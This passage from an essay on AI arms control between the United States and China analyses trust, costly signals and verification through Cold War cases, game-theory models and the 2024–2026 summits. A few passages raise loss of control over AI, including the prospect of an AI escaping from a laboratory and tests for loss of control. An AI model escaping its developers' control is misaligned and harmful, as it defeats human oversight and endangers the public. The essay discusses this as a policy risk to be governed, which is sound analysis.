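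In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and Britain was already promoting a treaty to ban them. According to Milton Leitenberg's statement to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text and dropped Britain's proposed research ban and inspection provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

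Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to expand the programme massively to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Because the documents are still secret, Zilinskas says only that the leadership decided between 1969 and 1971. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At least seven of its plants were kept in reserve and together could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with ways to deliver them.

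Brezhnev's government was therefore preparing to break the treaty when it signed, which makes this a case of insincerity rather than a commitment problem. It is still relevant to the presumption of concern, because the government's signature was unreliable even though Soviet citizens were exposed to epidemics.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. Official records list 66 deaths, according to HISTORY.com's *Deadly anthrax poison released from Soviet bio-weapons plant* (2009), while other accounts collected by Chas Bartolome (2022) range from 64 to 300. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States raised its suspicions with the Soviet Union in March 1980 but made no formal complaint under the treaty, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

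The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for more than a decade after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. This is evidence that Soviet leaders would put some of their own people at risk for a weapon, but not that they would have risked millions. Because the leak killed only dozens, it could have persuaded them that even a serious accident was bearable. Rulers who had survived several small AI accidents could make the same mistake.

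### What Moscow believed about Washington

Soviet officials had some reason to think that the Americans were cheating too, because parts of the American government had told them so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, although Nixon had largely kept his promise. Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" and says that the CIA and the National Security Council learned of it only in early 1971. It ended by the middle of that year.

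Accounts differ on how much damage the deception did. In their history of the programme, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that Soviet officials expanded anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. In his statement two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right if Moscow had its own reasons to cheat and then made more anthrax because of its false belief about the United States.

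Scientists may have supplied one of those reasons. According to Zilinskas, Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists "played the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. The programme gave a group of people a stake in continuing it.

Gorbachev signed large nuclear arms agreements and, unlike Brezhnev, had inherited the biological weapons programme. Politburo documents show that he knew about it, but he repeatedly denied it to the American and British governments, which pressed him or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and that his power was collapsing. A colonel from the programme brought the official denial to Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, who said he knew "none of what is written here is true" (CISSM, 2013).

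Boris Yeltsin's promise to abolish the germ weapons programme is the closest example of a sincere promise that failed. As Russia's president in 1992, he admitted to the American and British leaders that the programme had existed, and promised to end it and dismiss the officials in charge. He seems to have thought that a decree would be enough. According to Leitenberg, the officials kept their jobs. Later that year Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, but its negotiators had let the talks fail by 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors in 2014. Yeltsin had little use for germ weapons himself. He probably meant his promise, but then didn't make the political effort needed to get his army to keep it.

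An AI agreement would face a similar problem if a president or general secretary promised a pause but then became too busy or too weak to enforce it. But the convention had no inspections, so its failure doesn't show that an agreement with inspections would fail.

### A ban that both sides kept

The test ban Kennedy argued for at American University held up better than the informal pause before it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty. In August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume, and two months later it exploded the largest bomb in history. Preparing the new tests must have taken months, so Soviet engineers presumably began while their government was still observing the pause. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Neither superpower is known to have carried out such a test since.

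Both governments had reason to comply with the test ban treaty out of concern for their own people, because fallout from their own tests was reaching their citizens. The treaty's terms gave them another reason. It allowed underground tests, and both countries carried out hundreds of them, so neither fell behind by obeying. A secret test in the atmosphere would have been hard to hide and would have gained little over a legal one underground. In Powell's terms, cheating would have caused almost no shift in power. A pause on the most capable AI would be harder to keep, because it would forbid the work that could benefit a cheater most.

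### Sharing the breakthrough

Governments could also try to prevent the shift in power. Fearon noted that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its strength, because keeping them might provoke an attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that had won territory let its rivals take some too.

AI models are easier to share than territory, because a copy costs almost nothing. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that neither country could dominate the other if the leader always gave the laggard its best model. They think disarmament would sacrifice too much, because the same models could cure diseases and create wealth. In the example where war destroys 20% of the prize, the two sides wouldn't have to share equally, and a bargain remains possible as long as the stronger side's chance of winning stays below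 about 83%.

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a government could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret, which is the problem of hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They therefore propose a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world. It would combine a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would channel their AI investment into it. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's model. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running it roughly equally, since a model is of little use without the chips to run it.

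The joint laboratory would make secret work harder, because a cheater would have to outdo the combined talent of both countries. But each government would still have to promise not to run a rival project, and a small team that left with the laboratory's latest ideas might need only a short time to get ahead. If most of the laboratory's chips were in the United States, a president could also seize them in a crisis, and Chinese officials would know that when they signed the agreement.

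The plan is also hard to reconcile with restraint. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful, because neither side would fear losing to the other. But both governments would feel secure only while the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, so it would have to speed up whenever a private company or a third country came close. Sharing a model also gives twice as many people the chance to misuse it or lose control of it. A ruler might accept these risks if he feared conquest more than catastrophe, but he would have reason to hesitate if his main fear was for his people's survival.

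It is also unclear why the United States, as the leader, would agree. It would give away more than it received, and many in Washington would rather keep their lead than share it. In Fearon's model, a rising state shares because it fears an attack. If nuclear weapons make an attack unlikely, the United States has less reason to share.

In 1946 the United States offered to share control of a decisive technology, atomic energy. Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of its production, with inspectors and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its few bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and was already trying to build its own. Each government asked the other to give up its advantage first and trust a promise about what would happen afterwards.

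## How an offer can show that it is sincere

A government that gives something up before its rival has promised anything usually reveals more about its intentions than a speech would.

"We want our people to live too" is cheap talk, meaning that a leader can say it without giving anything up or committing to anything. Suppose American officials see a 40% chance that China's leaders would keep to an AI pause, and then hear Xi say that he wants his people to survive. A leader would say this whether or not he planned to keep to the pause, so the officials should still put the chance at 40%. The statement may even be true of a leader who plans to cheat, because he can love his people and think they are safest if China wins.

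An act raises a leader's estimate that his rival is honest if a cheat is less likely than an honest leader to perform it. If every honest leader would take some expensive step but only one cheat in four would, an estimate of 40% rises to 73%, which is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25). If only one cheat in ten would, it rises to 87%. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a ruler with a catastrophe cost of 2 needed 79% confidence in his rival before he would pause, so only the second step would persuade him.

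### Concessions that a cheat would not copy

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that the United States make small unilateral concessions and invite the Soviet Union to match them. The political scientist Andrew Kydd later worked out when such gestures should convince a rational enemy, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy government has the preferences of the trust game, and an untrustworthy one has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each government knows its own type but can only estimate how likely the other is to be trustworthy. A trustworthy government can raise the other's estimate with a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating.

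A concession shows sincerity only if it hurts an untrustworthy government more than a trustworthy one, for instance by using up a chance to cheat. Spending a lot of money is not enough, because both kinds of government gain equally from being trusted. In the two tables in the first section, winning the rival's trust raises either government's payoff from 2, for a mutual race, to 4. The trustworthy government gets 4 from mutual restraint, and the untrustworthy one gets it by racing while its rival holds back. If a trustworthy government would spend $10 billion to be believed, an untrustworthy one would spend the same amount.

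Kydd gets this effect by letting the governments play twice. In a simplified version, a share *x* of what they are competing for is at stake in the first round and the rest in the second. Each restrains itself in the second round only if both did so in the first, except that an untrustworthy government always races in the second. If *t* is the chance that the rival is trustworthy, the expected payoffs are:

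| | Holds back in round one | Races in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy government | 2 + 2*t* − *x* + *tx* | 2 + *tx* |
| Untrustworthy government | 2 + 2*t* − *x* | 2 + 2*tx* |

A trustworthy government will hold back in the first round if *x* is no more than 2*t*. An untrustworthy one will race immediately, revealing its type, if *x* is at least 2*t*/(1 + 2*t*). The first step distinguishes the two types only if its size, *x*, lies between those limits. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for a case in which holding back while the other side races is a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1.

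| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | Share to risk first | Share to risk first if holding back alone is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% to 20% | 3.0% to 3.1% |
| 20% | 29% to 40% | 6.5% to 6.9% |
| 40% | 44% to 80% | 15% to 17% |

If each government sees a 20% chance that the other is honest, a cheat would copy any first step that risks less than 29% of the stakes in order to set up a bigger betrayal, and an honest government would refuse to risk more than 40%. If they played only once, the honest government would hold back only if it saw at least a 50% chance that the other was honest. Kydd concludes that governments that start with little trust can still build it if they choose gestures of the right size. The first step has to be smaller when they trust each other less.

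The prospects are much worse in the last column, where one betrayal could ruin a country. The range there is so narrow that no real government, guessing at its rival's preferences, could expect to land within it. The method also requires a contest that governments can divide into parts. A country can withdraw a tenth of its tanks, but it cannot risk just 7% of a contest that a single AI breakthrough would settle. Even a successful signal shows only what a government wants now, so it does not solve the commitment problem.

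### When talk is enough

Talk can help under some conditions, which the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2004) identified in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to buy new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, *c*, but not its rival's. A government that arms alone gains *μ*, and one that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses *d*. Governments with a cost below *μ* arm whatever the rival does. All the others would prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if they were sure the rival would.

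A very small share of aggressive governments can lead every government to arm. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, *μ* is 0.4 and *d* is 10. Only the 5% of governments with a cost below 0.4 would arm whatever their rival does. But a government with a cost of 0.8 that knows about this 5% does better on average by arming than by trusting its rival, so it arms too. That raises the share that will arm to 11%, which frightens governments with somewhat higher costs into arming. The share then rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain in this game if, for every possible cost *c*, multiplying *d* by the chance that the rival's cost is below *c* gives at least *c*.

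In the next version of the model, the governments can exchange messages before choosing whether to arm. This is cheap talk, meaning that sending a message uses no resources and nobody has to tell the truth. If the chance of meeting a government that would arm regardless is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens, because the messages carry enough information to stop the fear from spreading. Cheap talk can therefore prevent a race between two governments that are almost certainly in a trust game and are held back from cooperating only by a small doubt.

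Kennedy's successors and the Soviets had more than a small doubt about whether the other side would race whatever happened, and Washington and Beijing probably do too. Nobody can say exactly how small the doubt has to be, since it depends on the payoffs, but an American official who sees a one-in-four chance that China would race regardless has far more than a small doubt. Even when the doubt is small enough, talk might not prevent the race, because any game of this kind has another equilibrium in which both sides assume that talk means nothing and race as they would have without it.

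Still, the result means that the argument from shared survival can help make an offer credible, which its critics tend to deny. If both governments came to believe that AI might kill everyone, each would know that few rulers would want to race alone, and a plain statement from the other side might then be enough to show that it was sincere. Persuading rulers that the danger is real would therefore make their offers more believable than repeated assurances that they care about their people.

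### How people judge an enemy's offer

These models assume that governments weigh evidence correctly. The Stanford psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger gave reasons to doubt this in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In one experiment, researchers stopped pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area and described a proposal for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, varying only the name of its author. The table shows how many people thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly.

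| Supposed author | Thought it even or good for the United States |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Ross and Stillinger called this reactive devaluation, a tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. Some of this devaluation may be sensible. Gorbachev presumably would not have proposed cuts that hurt the Soviet Union, so his name on the plan is evidence that it was good for the Soviet Union. But anyone who concludes that it was therefore bad for the United States is assuming that one side's gain is the other's loss, and so that the two countries are not in a trust game.

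The middle row may be the most useful to diplomats. Respondents rated a plan from neutral experts almost as highly as one from their own president, so a government that wants a fair hearing for an AI proposal might do well to let such experts make it. The respondents were passers-by judging a short description, whereas a president would have advisers to read the details. But the president would also have to defend the agreement to people much like the respondents.

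Asking people to see the matter through the other side's eyes, as Sting and Kennedy did, might reduce the discount. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), with parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They studied the security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself and its neighbour sees this as a threat. Members of both publics reasoned as the theory predicts, and failed to see how threatening their own country's defensive measures could look from outside.

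Some respondents first had to consider the situation from the other country's point of view. Kertzer and colleagues found that scholars, who had often recommended this as a remedy, had overstated its benefits, and that it can backfire when people feel that the other side threatens their goals or identity. That seems plausible for AI, because an American who tries to imagine Xi's view of superintelligence may picture a man who wants to get it first as well as a worried grandfather.

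### Gorbachev's test moratorium and troop cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev made two kinds of unilateral offer within four years, and they show how much the choice of concession matters.

In July 1985, a few months after taking office, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, dismissing the offer as propaganda and saying that the Soviets had just finished a burst of tests while the United States still had weapons to develop. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times anyway, and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt.

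A hostile Soviet leader might well have made the same offer. At first it meant giving up five months of tests just after a busy period of testing. He could end the pause whenever he liked, and it embarrassed Washington in front of Western peace movements. The extensions were a better signal because each one delayed Soviet weapons further. But the pause removed none of the weapons that frightened the West. In Kydd's terms, the first step was too small, because a leader who planned to cheat could have taken it without giving up much.

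Gorbachev made the second offer in a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, and he asked NATO for nothing in return. He promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, roughly a tenth, within two years. He would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks, along with their assault-landing and river-crossing units. Including the European part of the Soviet Union, the cuts came to 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

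NATO most feared a sudden Soviet advance into West Germany, which would have required tanks and bridging equipment. A Soviet leader who planned such an attack would have lost a great deal by giving some of this equipment up. One who only wanted to defend his country lost much less, because the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons and its alliance would still have had more tanks than NATO. The concession was large enough to matter but left the Soviet Union safe, which roughly describes the middle of Kydd's range.

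The offer also hurt Gorbachev politically at home. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, stepped down at the time of the speech. Many observers took this as a protest, although he gave his health as the reason.

Even so, the speech did not settle the question in Washington. The new president, George H. W. Bush, began with a long review of policy towards Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble inside the Western alliance. In May, Bush said that the Soviets would have to earn a new relationship because "promises are never enough". Later that year, Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. This removed most of the remaining doubt, because no Soviet leader with aggressive plans for Europe would have allowed those governments to fall.

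Sceptics had good reason to doubt Gorbachev's sincerity. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, so giving up an army the state couldn't afford was not much of a sacrifice, and he might have wanted only a breathing space. Costly signals are generally hard to judge because they show sincerity only when a government gives up more than it would have anyway, and outsiders have to guess what it would have given up anyway. The Soviet germ weapons programme also continued throughout, so although the tank cuts were good evidence of Soviet intentions about a land war in Europe, they were no evidence of its intentions about biological weapons.

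### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to at a summit the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. Taking part required only a day of diplomats' time from each side, so it was almost no evidence of what either government would give up.

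In Lima that November, Biden and Xi reached the first substantive agreement, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was sensible, but it required very little of either side. Biden gave up nothing, because the United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022. Xi may have given up slightly more, because a country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to consider automatic retaliation, in case a first strike kills the people who would order it. China had also suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States that summer over American arms sales to Taiwan, so some officials in Beijing may have seen any nuclear statement as a concession.

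Few rulers want to give a machine control of their nuclear weapons, whatever they think of their people or their rivals, so a hostile government would have agreed to the Lima statement as readily as a friendly one. It could also have broken the agreement later without anybody noticing.

### China's governance plan

Li Qiang, China's premier, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan covered safety along with computing infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. According to The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, China launched the organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members, and it soon had 37, mostly from the Global South.

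Running such a body costs China some money, and if it ever adopted strict rules, China would find them awkward to ignore. So far, though, China has gained from the organisation, which gives it a leading voice among countries that might buy Chinese models and makes it compare well with the United States, which opposes global regulation. The Standard likens the organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on China, to the rival alliances of the Cold War.

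The proposal may still be sincere. China would want an international body to deal with superintelligence if it were frightened of the technology, but it would also want one for the influence if it intended to race. A credible signal has to be something China would avoid if it intended to race. A binding limit on the largest Chinese training runs would have been such a signal, but the plan did not contain one.

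### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced nothing that would restrain either country's AI. The lasting bodies it created were a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which began operating in September, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Board of Trade covers goods that neither side considers sensitive, which excludes the most advanced chips.

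The summit in Washington that September was more productive. The White House announced a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI. According to China's account, Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

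Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other.

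The Americans also stated the limits of their offer. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to CBS News, Trump told reporters that he would rather not share technology with China, explaining, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". These remarks are more believable than most assurances because a government trying to lull its rival would be unlikely to make them.

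Both governments gave up very little by setting up the channel, but they could lose a good deal by using it. A government that reported an AI escaping from one of its laboratories would be admitting a failure and might reveal how advanced its systems were, so it would be tempted to say nothing. China's record with other hotlines is not encouraging. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. If either government promptly used the AI channel to report an embarrassing accident, that would be better evidence of its sincerity than the agreement to create the channel.

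### Shenzhen

The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. Both comparisons would have required some disclosure, and a test result can reveal a model's capabilities.

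Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. The exchange seems to have consisted only of their own conversation. Accounts of the meeting describe no comparison of testing methods, no definition of an incident and no date for the channel to open. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. He had said much the same before.

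Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no military limits, as the Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

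How much each side gives up by making the promise depends on what counts as involvement. volny.centrum.cz asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could simply approve the whole operation. If one approval is enough, neither army gives up anything, because no general wants a computer to start a war without him. If each strike needs its own approval, both armies could give up a lot, especially China's. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. China would give up part of that advantage by accepting the strict version in writing, and the United States would give up speed too. Bessent meant to reassure Americans when he said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but that is also why the agreement reveals so little.

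Trump then announced in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He had called warnings about AI a hoax in September, so this was a large change of tone. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no content, timetable or method for the guardrails. The announcement may have hurt him with supporters who want no regulation at all, but it may also have helped him, since voters had just punished his party and the country was suffering a series of technical outages.

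The United States took a step that cost money on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

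An official in Beijing could reasonably give the chip rule more weight than the guardrails, because it costs American companies sales. The motive behind the rule is harder to judge, because a government would restrict chips whether it wanted to dominate China or wanted a pause and feared that China would use the pause to catch up.

Trump also made small concessions on chips. American media reported that he had put off tougher limits before the trip. He told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Selling them then would give up little. The best chip China could buy with a licence in November was the H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them, so even that permission gave Beijing little that it wanted.

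Xi mainly offered ceremony. He met Trump at the airport, giving up a little prestige by breaking nearly five decades of precedent, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China also held off retaliating over the chip rule. These gestures are decent evidence that Xi wants to keep the relationship calm, but he would want that whether he meant to slow China's AI down or to gain time for it. Zhu Feng, a scholar of international relations at Nanjing University, warned Chinese readers against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

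Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". This friendly assurance illustrates the commitment problem, because Trump has to leave office in January 2029. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, the economist Guo Shan told CNA that he had less room to keep his promises. She also doubted that the two sides could manage a larger bargain when they had yet to carry out a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade each way. She thought talks on AI safety had become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because Chinese officials no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington.

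### A dearer offer

By Kydd's standard, every offer the two governments made on AI between 2024 and November 2026 was too small to show sincerity, because a government intending to race could also have made it. That doesn't prove that either government intends to race. Honest governments also make small offers, particularly when they fear being exploited. Gorbachev's moratorium, for example, came three years before his tank cuts.

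The United States could take a larger first step because it is ahead. If Trump is right that it leads by at least a year, it could halt its largest training runs for two months and still be ahead. Two months is about 17% of a twelve-month lead. If one crudely treats that lead as the thing at stake, the halt would be just large enough to mean something to a Chinese government that saw a 10% chance that Washington was trustworthy. But Americans who think that falling behind would be a disaster would want a far smaller step, as the last column of the table shows, and Chinese officials could dismiss a smaller step as a trick.

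China is behind, so a pause of its own would leave it more exposed. It could instead give up something that would matter mainly if it intended a secret sprint. For example, it could pass a law that made its companies stop training any model that failed a test for loss of control. An honest government that feared such models would give up little under this law, but a government that planned to keep racing despite the danger would have to break the law or accept a serious hindrance. The same law would be a good signal from the United States for the same reason.

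Any of these steps would work only if the other side could see it. NATO could count Gorbachev's tanks as they left Eastern Europe by train, but a halted AI training run looks much like an active one from the outside.

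## How checking and threats can replace trust

A government may be able to detect cheating by a rival when it can't tell whether that rival is sincere. Even a ruler who would like to race has a reason to keep his promise if inspectors would probably catch him breaking it, whether or not he cares about his people.

### How much checking a ruler needs

Suppose a ruler values mutual restraint at 3 and successful cheating at 4. Getting caught is worth 1, because the other side then races too. If *p* is the chance that the other side catches him in time, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is no more than the value of restraint when *p* is at least one third.

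A ruler who thinks a secret project could end in disaster needs less watching. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe he sees in cheating and −*C* the value he puts on one. Undetected cheating is then worth *X* = 4(1 − *q*) − *qC* to him, and he keeps his promise if:

*p* ≥ (*X* − 3)/(*X* − 1)

If *X* is 3 or less, he keeps his promise without any checking. The table shows the chance of detection needed to make him keep it.

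| Catastrophe cost (*C*) | He sees no risk | He sees a 5% risk | He sees a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 29% | 17% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 13% | None |

(*C* is on the same scale as the 3 and the 4 here, so its values don't match those in the model by Roussel and colleagues.)

A ruler's concern for his people can therefore replace inspections, but only if he also believes in the danger. Since neither government seems to put the chance of catastrophe near 10%, the middle column probably describes them better than the last one. In that column, even a ruler with a *C* of 10 needs some monitoring.

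For simplicity, the formula assumes that the other side is complying, that nobody accuses an innocent government, and that inspectors stop a cheater's project before it can cause a catastrophe. It also treats detection as a single event. To have a one-third chance of detecting a secret project that takes a year, inspectors need a monthly chance of just over 3%. If the project takes only a month, they need a 33% chance in that month.

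A bigger difficulty is that inspectors don't know the ruler's *C* or how much risk the ruler sees. Suppose American officials see a 70% chance that China's leaders have a *C* of 2 and fear a 15% risk, and a 30% chance that they see no risk. Inspections that catch 5% of cheats would deter only the first kind of leader, so the officials would be 70% confident of compliance. To be certain, they would need inspections good enough to deter leaders who see no danger, and then their assumptions about Chinese concern would hardly matter.

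### Why states so rarely let inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that arms control is rare because access that is good enough to expose cheating may also expose weaknesses that the other side could use in a war or an arms race. Without this risk, by the arithmetic above, arms control ought to be common, since a government could nearly always admit enough inspectors to make cheating hopeless.

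In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. An agreement saves both of them the cost of a conflict, and the watching state can use that saving, *S*, to reward compliance. Without inspectors, an agreement is possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A year's secret effort costs *k* and has a chance λ of producing the new weapon, which is worth *G* to the cheat. The left side is the reward the cheat expects to lose, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the watchers, with probability τ, spot the effort first. As before, δ is how much next year counts compared with this year.

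Suppose δ is 0.9, *S* is 2, *G* is 8 and *k* is 0.1. If a year's effort has a 10% chance of success, the watchers have to spot 27% of the efforts that haven't yet succeeded, and this rises to 68% if the chance is 20%. A technology that can produce a sudden breakthrough therefore needs much closer watching.

Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to verify an arms agreement. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and foreign agents could easily see it. They never managed to limit armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so an agreement on air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning Britain's military weakness.

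When satellites and spies are not enough, inspectors have to see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In some cases no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections gave away no military advantage, an agreement would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

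Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. To prove that Iraq had stopped, inspectors would have had to search his palaces and question the office that handled both the concealment of weapons and his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

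Saddam Hussein's wish to survive made him refuse the inspections that could have shown he was telling the truth about his weapons, even though people usually offer a ruler's wish to survive as a reason to believe him. However, the inspections would have had to go on indefinitely, because he meant to restart the weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

The Americans and Soviets found a way around the problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, the plan was to use a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

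### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe applied this reasoning to AI in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, an idea from their earlier article *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). A technology is in the dead zone if its civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Outsiders then can't detect cheating without inspections that would reveal far too much about the country.

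Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspections could reveal too much. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an AI inspector might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model, which would be valuable to rival armies and companies.

Under one proposal, the leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or safety procedures. Policy has made military and civilian technology easier to distinguish before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so observers could tell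 them apart in satellite images.

A cartel might make ordinary arms control easier, but it would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI. If a company built superintelligence to design medicines, its civilian purpose would not make it safer. Because the danger does not depend on purpose, a limit on the size of training runs would apply to civilian and military models alike. Inspectors would not have to tell them apart, which weakens the case for pessimism about arms control. They would still have to measure the run without learning much else. In *AI Verification* (2026), Ben Harack of Oxford argues that new tools could do this, making AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

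### Learning how far ahead the rival is

A government may also learn from inspections how capable its rival is, which would affect how both behave if the agreement collapses. In Armstrong's model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but only when small leads are decisive. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck to that model and worked out how decisive small leads must be for this to happen.

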